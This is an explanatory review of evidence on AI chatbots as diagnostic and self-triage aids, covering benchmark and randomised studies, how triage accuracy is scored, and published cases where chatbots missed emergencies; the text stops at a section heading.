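# Chatbots as diagnostic aids in primary care and self-triage: the evidence and the risk of missed serious diagnoses

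## What does it mean for a chatbot to diagnose or triage, and how is it scored?

A chatbot is a product that lets people type questions to a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. Members of the public ask chatbots what might be causing a symptom and whether they can wait to seek care. Doctors in primary care, where patients usually go first, use them for second opinions.

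In *CARE-BENCH*, a test of the advice that LLMs give to patients, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) sent ChatGPT-5.5 a message on 20 May 2026 saying that the user felt dizzy and asking what to do. The reply first advised sitting or lying down, then calling 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a long list of signs such as chest pain, fainting or trouble speaking. It then listed some common causes (low blood sugar, dehydration, poor sleep, anxiety, a medicine) and ended with a few questions about the dizziness.

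That reply mixes two answers. The causes are a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The advice about lying down or calling 911 is a disposition, a recommended level and timing of care, which can range from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Choosing a disposition is triage, and when people do it for themselves it is self-triage. A dizzy person could reasonably take the reply to mean either "call 911" or "eat something". Hua and colleagues judged that the chatbot should have asked for the missing facts, with brief precautions, before choosing any level of care.

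Triage advice can be right even when nobody knows the diagnosis. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, give the example of severe chest pain with breathlessness, which calls for emergency care whatever the cause. A correct diagnosis can also come with wrong triage advice. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, tested 22 symptom checkers, the apps and websites that did this job before chatbots. In 234 evaluations an app put the correct diagnosis first, but in 88 of those (38%) its triage advice was wrong. Only about half of the 88 errors were on the side of caution. Schmieding and colleagues suspect that developers had attached the wrong urgency to some conditions. Health systems differ in where they send people, but probably not much in what they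 count as an emergency. The 38% figure doesn't apply to chatbots, because an LLM writes both answers in one text, but the reason for scoring diagnosis and triage separately still does.

### Who asks, and about what

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. The most common physical health use was looking up symptoms or conditions (27% of all adults), and 16% had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is self-triage in the strict sense. In The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, described using ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment.

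Of people who had asked a chatbot about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Younger adults were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 21% had asked and not followed up, about twice the share among older people. In a second KFF survey (2026) of 2,480 adults in May, 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

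Polls depend on what people remember and admit to, so chatbot logs are a useful addition. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from around the world in January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned a particular person's symptoms or condition, and one in seven of those were about somebody other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent. Questions about symptoms rose in the evening and at night, when most clinics are shut. The one-in-five figure is probably an underestimate, because the classifier filed ambiguous questions under general information, which made up over 40% of the total. The researchers work for Microsoft, and they could see what people asked but not what they did next.

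The personal share may be larger elsewhere. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT in four Global South countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria. Roughly a third were questions about symptoms, conditions and care.

### Symptom checkers before chatbots

Symptom checkers, many of them built on fixed rules, have offered diagnoses and triage advice for well over a decade. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, BMJ, 2015) reported the first broad test of them, which ran 45 written cases through 23 checkers. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and somewhere in the top 20 in 58%. Their triage advice was right in 57% of evaluations overall, including 80% for emergencies, 55% for cases that needed ordinary care and 33% for cases that people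 could have managed at home. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 US adults without medical training triaged 60.9% of the same cases correctly on average, against 58% for the 15 checkers compared, although the checkers were better at spotting emergencies. When Schmieding and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020, median triage accuracy had barely changed (55.8%, against 59.1% in 2015), but the median app recognised only 52% of emergencies, down from 86%. Only eight of the 15 triage apps from 2015 were still available, so the fall partly reflects a different set of products.

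### How a test turns an answer into a score

Much of the evidence comes from tests that use vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. Semigran and colleagues used 45, with 15 at each of three levels of urgency. Each answer is scored against a reference standard, the answer accepted as correct for that case. Most studies use a panel of physicians to set it. If two physicians agree that a case is an emergency and a chatbot suggests an appointment next week, the chatbot's answer is marked wrong. Some of the 19 studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed relied instead on a single triage nurse or on the study authors' own judgement. If the reference standard is mistaken, a tool's correct answer is marked wrong.

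Scoring a chatbot takes an extra step, because it answers in paragraphs and someone must decide what they recommend. Hua and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort every reply into one of four actions: ask for more information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. Two people then checked 120 of its decisions. One agreed with 95% and the other with 85%, so a gap of a few percentage points between two chatbots may come from sorting errors.

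The usual score for diagnosis is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k listed. The median app in the 2020 test had a top-1 accuracy of 45.5% and a top-10 accuracy of 71.1%. Counting more suggestions never lowers the score, but a worried person may not read all ten.

This table shows counts of the triage advice given by the 17 apps in Schmieding and colleagues' 2020 test that could recommend all three levels of care.

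| Advice from the app | Emergencies | Cases needing non-emergency care | Cases suited to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 116 | 26 | 6 |
| Non-emergency care | 80 | 147 | 99 |
| Self-care | 6 | 32 | 88 |
| Total | 202 | 205 | 193 |

The standard measures come straight out of it:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. The apps flagged 116 of 202 emergencies, or 57%. The 86 they missed are false negatives.
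- *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. Of the 398 cases that were not emergencies, the apps correctly left 366 alone, or 92%. The other 32 are false positives.
- *Under-triage* is advice less urgent than the reference standard calls for. It happened in 118 of 600 evaluations, or 20%.
- *Over-triage* is advice more urgent than the reference standard calls for. It happened in 131 of 600, or 22%.
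- *Base rate* is how common a condition is among the people being assessed. Emergencies made up 202 of the 600, or 34%.

That last figure is an artefact of the test, in which a third of the vignettes were emergencies. Real users bring a different mix of cases, and the mix strongly affects any overall accuracy figure. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, give an extreme example: if 5% of patient notes record a condition, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has it.

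Under-triage and over-triage also tend to trade off against each other, so how safe a model looks depends on which error is measured. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases, the lowest rate of the 11, but it recommended seeing a professional in 56.9% of cases where the right action was self-care or another question. Gemini Pro made this over-triage error in 14.6% of cases, but it failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

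### What each kind of study can show

The same score can mean very different things depending on how researchers obtained it. Five kinds of study are common in this field, listed here from least to most informative about what happens to a sick person.

Exam questions are the weakest test of a diagnostic chatbot. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, was among the early benchmarks for medical LLMs. McKinney and colleagues treat such sets as only an early signal, because they measure recall of facts more than usefulness and usually present a case at a single moment. The model also chooses from a short list that includes the right answer, which nobody at home has. Once a question set is public, it may end up in the training data for later models.

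Researchers can give vignettes to the model alone, with no list of options, and test triage as well as diagnosis. The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, did this, as did most of the LLM studies in Kopka and colleagues' review. Average triage accuracy in the review ranged from 57.8% to 70.0%, but the models it covered were from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations and are now old. They recognised 94.1% of non-emergency cases but only 10.8% of self-care cases, so they rarely told anyone to stay at home.

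Vignettes include all the relevant facts and few of the irrelevant ones a patient might mention. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, point out that vignettes often come from textbooks, and that clinicians mostly write them afterwards, with access to diagnoses and test results that no patient has at the start. Hua and colleagues' data give some idea of how much this helps. They released each case in stages, as a patient might, and scored the model's advice at every stage. With the short instruction, the 11 models chose the right action 58.4% of the time across all stages and 73.9% of the time once all the facts were in. Some of that gap may arise because asking another question is less often the right action at the final stage.

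In tests with simulated patients, an actor or a second LLM working from a script plays the patient, and the chatbot has to ask questions to get the facts. This tests history-taking, which a vignette cannot do. However, McKinney and colleagues note that simulated users typically need validation of their own. Hua and colleagues, discussing their own reconstructed cases, write that real users may leave out key details, answer indirectly, refuse care or misunderstand advice about which changes should worry them. A script that always answers the chatbot's questions will make the chatbot look better than it is. Simulated patients also don't have to act on the advice.

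In randomised vignette studies, participants act out medical scenarios, and some of them consult a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use an LLM or a source of their own choice. Participants decide what to type and how to interpret the reply, and the researchers score their final decisions. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups can be attributed to the chatbot. But the participants are not ill. They have read a tidy account of somebody else's symptoms, they are not in pain or frightened, and they do not have to go to hospital if they choose that answer.

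Only studies with patients test chatbots on real symptoms, and even these can leave the main question unanswered. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to agents built on the company's Gemini models between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five conversation styles. Diagnoses were more accurate with the four styles in which the agent drew out more information than with the one in which the user led, which is how most consumer chatbots work by default. Top-5 accuracy across the study was 77.7%.

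But the reference standard was the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them, and only 1,228 people reported one. Someone who stayed at home with a serious illness would have had no diagnosis to report, so could not have counted as a miss. The accuracy figure also measures only the list of conditions, not whether people went to the right place in time.

A full clinical trial would follow patients with and without a chatbot and compare their outcomes, but choosing which outcomes to measure is hard. McKinney and colleagues observe that the measures easiest to attribute to an LLM are often not the ones that matter most clinically, such as deaths, which have many other causes. The trial would also need to be large to measure missed emergencies reliably. If one user in 500 has an emergency, a trial of 2,000 patients would include about four, and whether the chatbot misses none or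 two would be largely luck.

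## Do people judge their own symptoms better with a chatbot than with a web search?

The most direct evidence, a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, suggests that people do not judge their symptoms better with a chatbot than with a web search. People who consulted a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people who used their usual sources at home, mostly search engines, and were worse at naming what might be wrong. The chatbots in that study ran on models from 2024. A later study by Google suggests that a chatbot does better when it leads the conversation, but the study had no web search group for comparison.

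### The Oxford study

Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, recruited UK adults between 21 August and 14 October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin in everyday life, ranging from a common cold to a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) and a bleed around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). Each scenario also included irrelevant details, such as the fact that the man with the haemorrhage is studying electrical engineering. Participants had to work out which facts were relevant.

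For each scenario, participants chose one of five dispositions, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had all agreed on the right disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions and marked the more serious ones as "red flags". The scoring was generous, because naming any one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct and there was no penalty for wrong guesses.

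One group of participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. AI summaries in search results were still in limited use, so searching differed more from asking a chatbot than it does now. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers, with at most two per person.

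The researchers also tested the models without users by giving them the full text of the scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of controls did. The controls were also 1.57 times more likely to name a red-flag condition (1.28 to 1.92), which is the result most relevant to missed serious diagnoses.

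*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) offers a possible reason why a search engine would bring dangerous conditions to mind more often. Search results can show people severe or unlikely conditions, which feeds health anxiety, whereas a chatbot combines its information into one coherent reply. Frightening search results may at least alert people to a dangerous possibility. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation.

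None of the chatbot groups clearly differed from the controls in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the controls did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

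Which of the two results matters more depends on what people need from a chatbot. Kopka and colleagues argue in their review that a diagnosis seems to be of little use to people without medical training, but that advice on where to seek care and how soon can be useful. By that measure, people in the study did about equally badly with and without a chatbot. Bean and colleagues write on their project website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. Their data support this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care.

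### Where the information was lost

To get credit with a chatbot's help, a participant usually had to report the important symptoms, the chatbot had to mention a relevant condition, and the participant had to include that condition in the final answer. Bean and colleagues measured how often a relevant condition was still present at different points.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
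|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| At some point in the chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Of the three models, Command R+ scored lowest on its own and highest in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversation scores overlap.

The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what was going wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, and any of these details might have pointed to gallstones. Patients often don't know which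 of their symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask about them.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two chats, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, its answers focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). One model gave a British user part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

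Even so, a relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds of chats, and the larger drop came between the chat and the user's answer. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points from the model working alone to the chat, then by at least another 34 from the chat to the user's answer.

The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was barely better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

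The design of the task could explain some of this last loss. A participant might have read about a possible lung clot, decided to go to hospital because of it, and then typed only "chest pain" as the reason. But that can't explain all of it, because people using GPT-4o and Command R+ also made worse choices about the level of care needed than those models did alone.

For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had used symptom checkers and LLMs, and found a similar division of labour. Users relied on the tool to gather and analyse information, but they put it together and made the final decision themselves. A user can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when the chatbot's answer is correct.

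Users' habits in the Oxford study varied a lot. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One seems to have deliberately held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Others coped well, including a user who corrected Llama 3 when it misread the symptoms in a kidney stone scenario and went on to reach the right conclusion.

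### Two messages about one haemorrhage

In the most alarming pair of transcripts, two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly recommended emergency care to the other.

The two messages were not quite identical, because only one participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. A severe headache that starts suddenly is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and a doctor would ask about it. So this is partly another case of a user leaving out an important detail.

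It doesn't excuse the reassuring reply, though. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is another emergency and was on the doctors' list for this scenario. If unsure, the chatbot could have asked how the headache began, and that might have been enough. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Separate tests measure how often chatbots under-triage emergencies when no user is involved.

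### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers usually test a medical chatbot before release with exam questions, simulated patients or both. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted these results.

The exam test used the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. It compared each model's exam score on a topic with the scores of people who had used that model on the matching scenario. The models scored higher than their users in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions, but the exam scores were largely unrelated to the users' scores. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

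This makes sense because exam questions test only the step that already worked. They don't measure whether a frightened student will mention that his headache was sudden, or whether he will notice the right condition in the reply.

Simulated patients seem to be a better test because they at least hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o and instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, consult the model being tested and then answer the same two questions. They ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants' results.

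The simulated patients' scores were too high, and adjusting them down would not fix the simulation, because it also failed to rank the scenarios correctly. For conditions, the simulated patients' scores on a scenario were unrelated to people's scores. For dispositions, the relationship was weak, with people scoring only 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher.

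The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten got it wrong. People given the same scenario disagree with one another because they notice different symptoms and phrase things differently, whereas ten runs of one model are more like repeated answers from one patient.

Developers still rely on simulations, partly because they are cheap. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides users through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, it put the right flowchart among its top three choices 95.29% of the time and followed the flowcharts' steps with 99.10% accuracy. The design is sensible because flowcharts ensure that the important questions get asked. The scores show that the software can interpret a simulated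 patient's answers, but it remains unknown whether real people would give usable answers or act on the advice.

Simulations can be made stricter. When researchers write the patient's lines in advance, the simulated patient reveals the decisive fact whether or not the chatbot asks for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) addresses this problem. On 28 July 2026, the researchers tested models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and also ran two of their cases (vomiting and calf pain) with a simulated patient who answered only the questions the chatbot asked. This setup can detect when a chatbot forgets to ask for an important fact, but not when a person reads a correct suggestion and disregards it.

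### When the chatbot leads the interview

A chatbot could ask people for important details they leave out. Breda and colleagues tested this in SymptomAI, Google's study of Fitbit users with real symptoms, published in May 2026. All five conversation styles in the study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google chose for its speed.

In the user-guided style, the agent had few instructions beyond keeping to health topics and listing possible conditions. In the other four, it had to interview the user. Two of these used the questions medical students learn for taking a history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. One asked a fixed set, and the other could adapt or skip questions. In the remaining two, the model chose the questions. One showed a provisional list of diagnoses after every answer, and the other showed a list only at the end.

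The four interview styles were more accurate than the user-guided one by 27.57% on average, though it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Top-5 accuracy was 77.5% for the two styles based on standard questions and 72.1% for the two that left the choice of questions to the model, a difference that could be due to chance. If the average across the four was about 75%, accuracy in the user-guided style was about 47% (if the figure means percentage points) or about 59% (if it means a relative increase), a big gap in either case.

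Part of the interviewing agents' advantage may come from the format. They had to finish with five diagnoses, while some user-guided chats ended without a list, and a full list is more likely to include the correct diagnosis, which is what top-5 accuracy measures. For one additional analysis, the researchers had to generate the missing lists afterwards. Still, the agents' questions probably account for much of the difference, because they address a failure that Bean and colleagues had seen in their transcripts.

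Two of the published conversations show the strengths and limits of a good interview. In one, a user reported an urgent need to urinate, lower abdominal pain and cloudy urine. The agent asked when this had started, how bad it was and whether there was any fever, then ranked a urinary tract infection first, which matched the diagnosis the user had reported. In the other, a user typed "Fatigue". The agent asked four questions at once, and the user replied "Headache". After more questions, the user added that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disorder of the thyroid, but the agent listed thyroid disorders only as one of about ten possible causes of fatigue. An agent's questions help only if users answer them, and several questions at once may be harder to answer than one.

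Across all five styles, the agent's top five diagnoses included the reported one for 72.6% of the 1,228 Fitbit users who reported a diagnosis. The paper's main text mistakenly gives 77.7% for this group. The tables assign that figure to a separate panel of 1,509 people, and the results for each type of illness add up only if the tables are right. The panel members never talked to the agent. They filled in a survey about a past illness, and the researchers rearranged their answers to look like a chat.

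SymptomAI's 72.6% measures what the agent listed, while the Oxford study's 34.5% measures what users wrote down afterwards, so the gap between them does not show that Google has solved the problem. Breda and colleagues cite the 34.5% and attribute the poor result largely to the incomplete or distorted information that users provide. The nearest Oxford equivalent to the 72.6% is the share of chats that mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66% to 73%. Those figures are similar, although the studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison. The SymptomAI study did not test whether users understood the list or picked the right item from it, which is where accuracy fell most in the Oxford study.

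The Google team also compared the agent with doctors in 517 conversations. For each one, two family physicians read the transcript, with the agent's diagnoses removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. A third physician then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them, and put the agent's first in over half of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The agent's lists also contained the reported diagnosis more often than the doctors' did. This advantage came from cases where the doctors were unsure. When they felt confident in their lists, they did about as well as the agent. But the doctors had only the transcripts to work from, and couldn't ask their own questions, examine anyone or order tests.

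Several features of the study limit what it can say about safety:

- The researchers removed conversations that contained too little information for a plausible diagnosis. Those are the conversations in which communication had failed most badly, so 72.6% overstates how often the system works for everyone who tries it.
- Some participants already had the diagnosis they reported before the chat, and people who have lived with a condition for years may know which symptoms to mention.
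- Dangerous illnesses were scarce. The 1,228 diagnoses included five cancers, of which the agent listed three. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. There were also 29 infections, in a category that covers everything from ordinary viral illness to sepsis, and the agent listed 21 of them. The 105 heart and circulation problems are a larger group, but it mixes emergencies with long-term conditions, and the researchers do not report how many were urgent.
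- The interview prompts told the agent to recommend immediate care when the symptoms warranted it, but the researchers did not track whether people followed that advice.

SymptomAI is good evidence that a chatbot should ask questions before suggesting a diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether people would have done better with a search engine.

### Are the Oxford results out of date?

The Oxford study may not reflect how today's chatbots perform, because all three models it tested, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are only a lower bound on performance, but say it's unclear whether better models would help real users.

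The study's figures suggest where a better model could help. The models alone already scored 94.9% on naming conditions, so more medical knowledge could add about five points at most. The big losses came from what users left out and what they missed in the models' replies. To reduce those losses, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make the important possibility hard to miss. There is more room for improvement in advice about how urgently to seek care, which the old models got right only 56.3% of the time even when given all the facts.

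Breda and colleagues partly tested this with Google's data by giving the saved conversations to Gemini models released after the study had started and asking for new lists of diagnoses. Newer and larger models were consistently more accurate, but only slightly. Even a better model can't recover a symptom that nobody mentioned in the conversation. The newer models might have interviewed people better, but this method can't test that.

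Hua and colleagues' 2026 test suggests the same, since even GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries did worse when given only part of a case. But the test involved no real users, so it didn't measure the last step.

Another criticism, from an outside expert quoted in heise online's article on the Oxford study, *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, is that the comparison with the models alone is somewhat misleading because people with expertise had probably written the queries. This has some merit, since the models received scenarios that doctors had written and revised, which contained much more than a patient would type. The 94.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit. But the criticism does not apply to the comparison between chatbot users and controls, where everyone started from the same scenario.

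Settling the matter requires repeating the randomised comparison with newer models, which at least one team has done on a large scale. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a trial in which 6,360 adults each read one of 48 vignettes and gave a first answer without help. They then answered again using either a search engine or one of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, v3 or r1. The researchers can compare the two answers to see how much each tool changed a person's mind, and in which direction. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

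The researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast, setting the limit at three minutes for the search group and six for the chatbot group. A chat does take longer than a search, but the higher limit could still remove more of the careless participants from the chatbot group and make the chatbot look better than it is.

Another trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, tests the explanation that Bean and colleagues proposed. The trial, which is still recruiting, compares a structured chatbot interface with a standard one, on the premise that people share incomplete symptoms and misread the advice they get. Better results with the structured interface would support the idea that conversation is the weak point. They would not show that chatbots are better than a web search, because both groups use an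 LLM.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

People might cope with an unreliable chatbot if they could tell when it was wrong. There is little good evidence on whether they can, and it isn't encouraging.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten people without medical training and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The lay readers rated all three chatbots favourably, with little difference between them, and their ratings only partly matched the physicians'. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. This is a problem for designers of medical chatbots, because the caveats and alternatives that make an answer complete also make it harder to follow.

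Ten readers are far too few to draw conclusions from, and these were young (about 25 on average) and well educated. The physicians flagged almost no invented facts in the answers, so the readers may have had little bad advice to spot. A better test would put serious errors in some of the answers and check which readers notice them.

When Bean and colleagues asked participants in the Oxford study to justify their choices, two seemed to have treated the chatbot as they would a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A confident tone is a poor guide, since a chatbot can sound just as sure when it wrongly recommends a dark room to someone with a brain haemorrhage. Participants tended to be more confident in their judgement of urgency when it was right. But those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family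 for medical questions, even though the controls had been better at identifying the condition.

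## How often do chatbots fail to send emergencies to hospital?

Several teams have tested chatbots on emergencies without involving users, so the misses can't be due to someone forgetting to mention a symptom such as a sudden headache. Miss rates range from 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, across 15 chatbots, to 51.6% of emergencies in a test of ChatGPT Health. The higher figure is based on only two illnesses and depends partly on how the researchers asked for the answer, but some of ChatGPT Health's misses are hard to attribute to the test.

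### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, based at Mount Sinai in New York, sent it 960 messages between 9 and 11 January for their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, that reasons before it answers.

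The team wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to an asthma attack. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, pulse and oxygen level. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance or transport.

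ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three doctors on the team used clinical guidelines to set the reference standard. They accepted only one letter as correct for half the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half.

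On the vignettes with one correct letter, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right for 93.0% of the B cases and 76.9% of the C cases. But it under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), choosing C in all 33. For cases that people could have managed at home, it over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by one level, and never advised going to an emergency department.

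ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the mild cases when it had only the symptoms, but 34.4% when it also had measurements. For example, it told a young man with a sore throat to see a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 responses. It told him to stay at home all 16 times once the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, but most people with a sore throat have had neither test.

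### Two patients behind the headline

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about only two patients, a 36-year-old having an asthma attack and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler had brought only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. This is worrying because fast breathing should clear carbon dioxide, and a rising level suggests exhaustion. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 13 of 16 responses with the measurements and 15 of 16 without them. In some explanations it correctly described the carbon dioxide result as an early warning, then played it down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

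According to the supplement to the ChatGPT Health study, the chatbot sent the patient in the ketoacidosis vignette to the emergency department all 16 times when it had only the symptoms. When it also had the blood results, which confirmed the diagnosis, it failed to do so five times out of 16. Several of those five answers named early or mild ketoacidosis but called other results, such as a normal potassium level, reassuring. Overall, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026), a trade news site, reported that it didn't tell patients with ketoacidosis to go.

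Before publication, one of the journal's referees questioned the small number of emergencies. According to the *Peer Review File*, the referee also argued that the chatbot hadn't really faced 960 separate tests, because changing the patient's race, sex or circumstances barely affected its answers.

In response, the Mount Sinai team tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. In all 128 responses, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the miss rate from 51.6% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

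Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. The asthma case fits this explanation, but one asthma patient and one ketoacidosis patient are too few to establish a general rule. None of the scenarios involved sepsis, which can also look mild before it becomes dangerous.

The reference standard may also have kept the number of emergencies low. For 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis, internal bleeding and a possible mini-stroke, the doctors accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of its responses to these scenarios. Those responses did not count as misses, but a stricter panel might have sent some of the patients to hospital at once.

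### When a relative plays down the symptoms

Half of the messages mentioned a relative or friend who thought the symptoms were not serious. In the borderline vignettes, where two answers were acceptable, this raised the share of responses that differed from ChatGPT Health's usual answer from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240).

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The probability of a change rose fourfold, not 11.7-fold. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger odds ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

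The odds ratio also makes the changes look more worrying than they were. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, which would be surprising if the chatbot had simply accepted the relative's view. After a reassuring comment, 30 of the 32 changed answers were still within the range the doctors accepted. In the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), although that difference could be due to chance. There is little evidence that the comments made the advice less safe, though they seem to have made it less stable in borderline cases.

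No other change to the patient's details had a clear effect. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but there were too few misses to rule out a substantial gap in either direction.

### Does the answer format create the misses?

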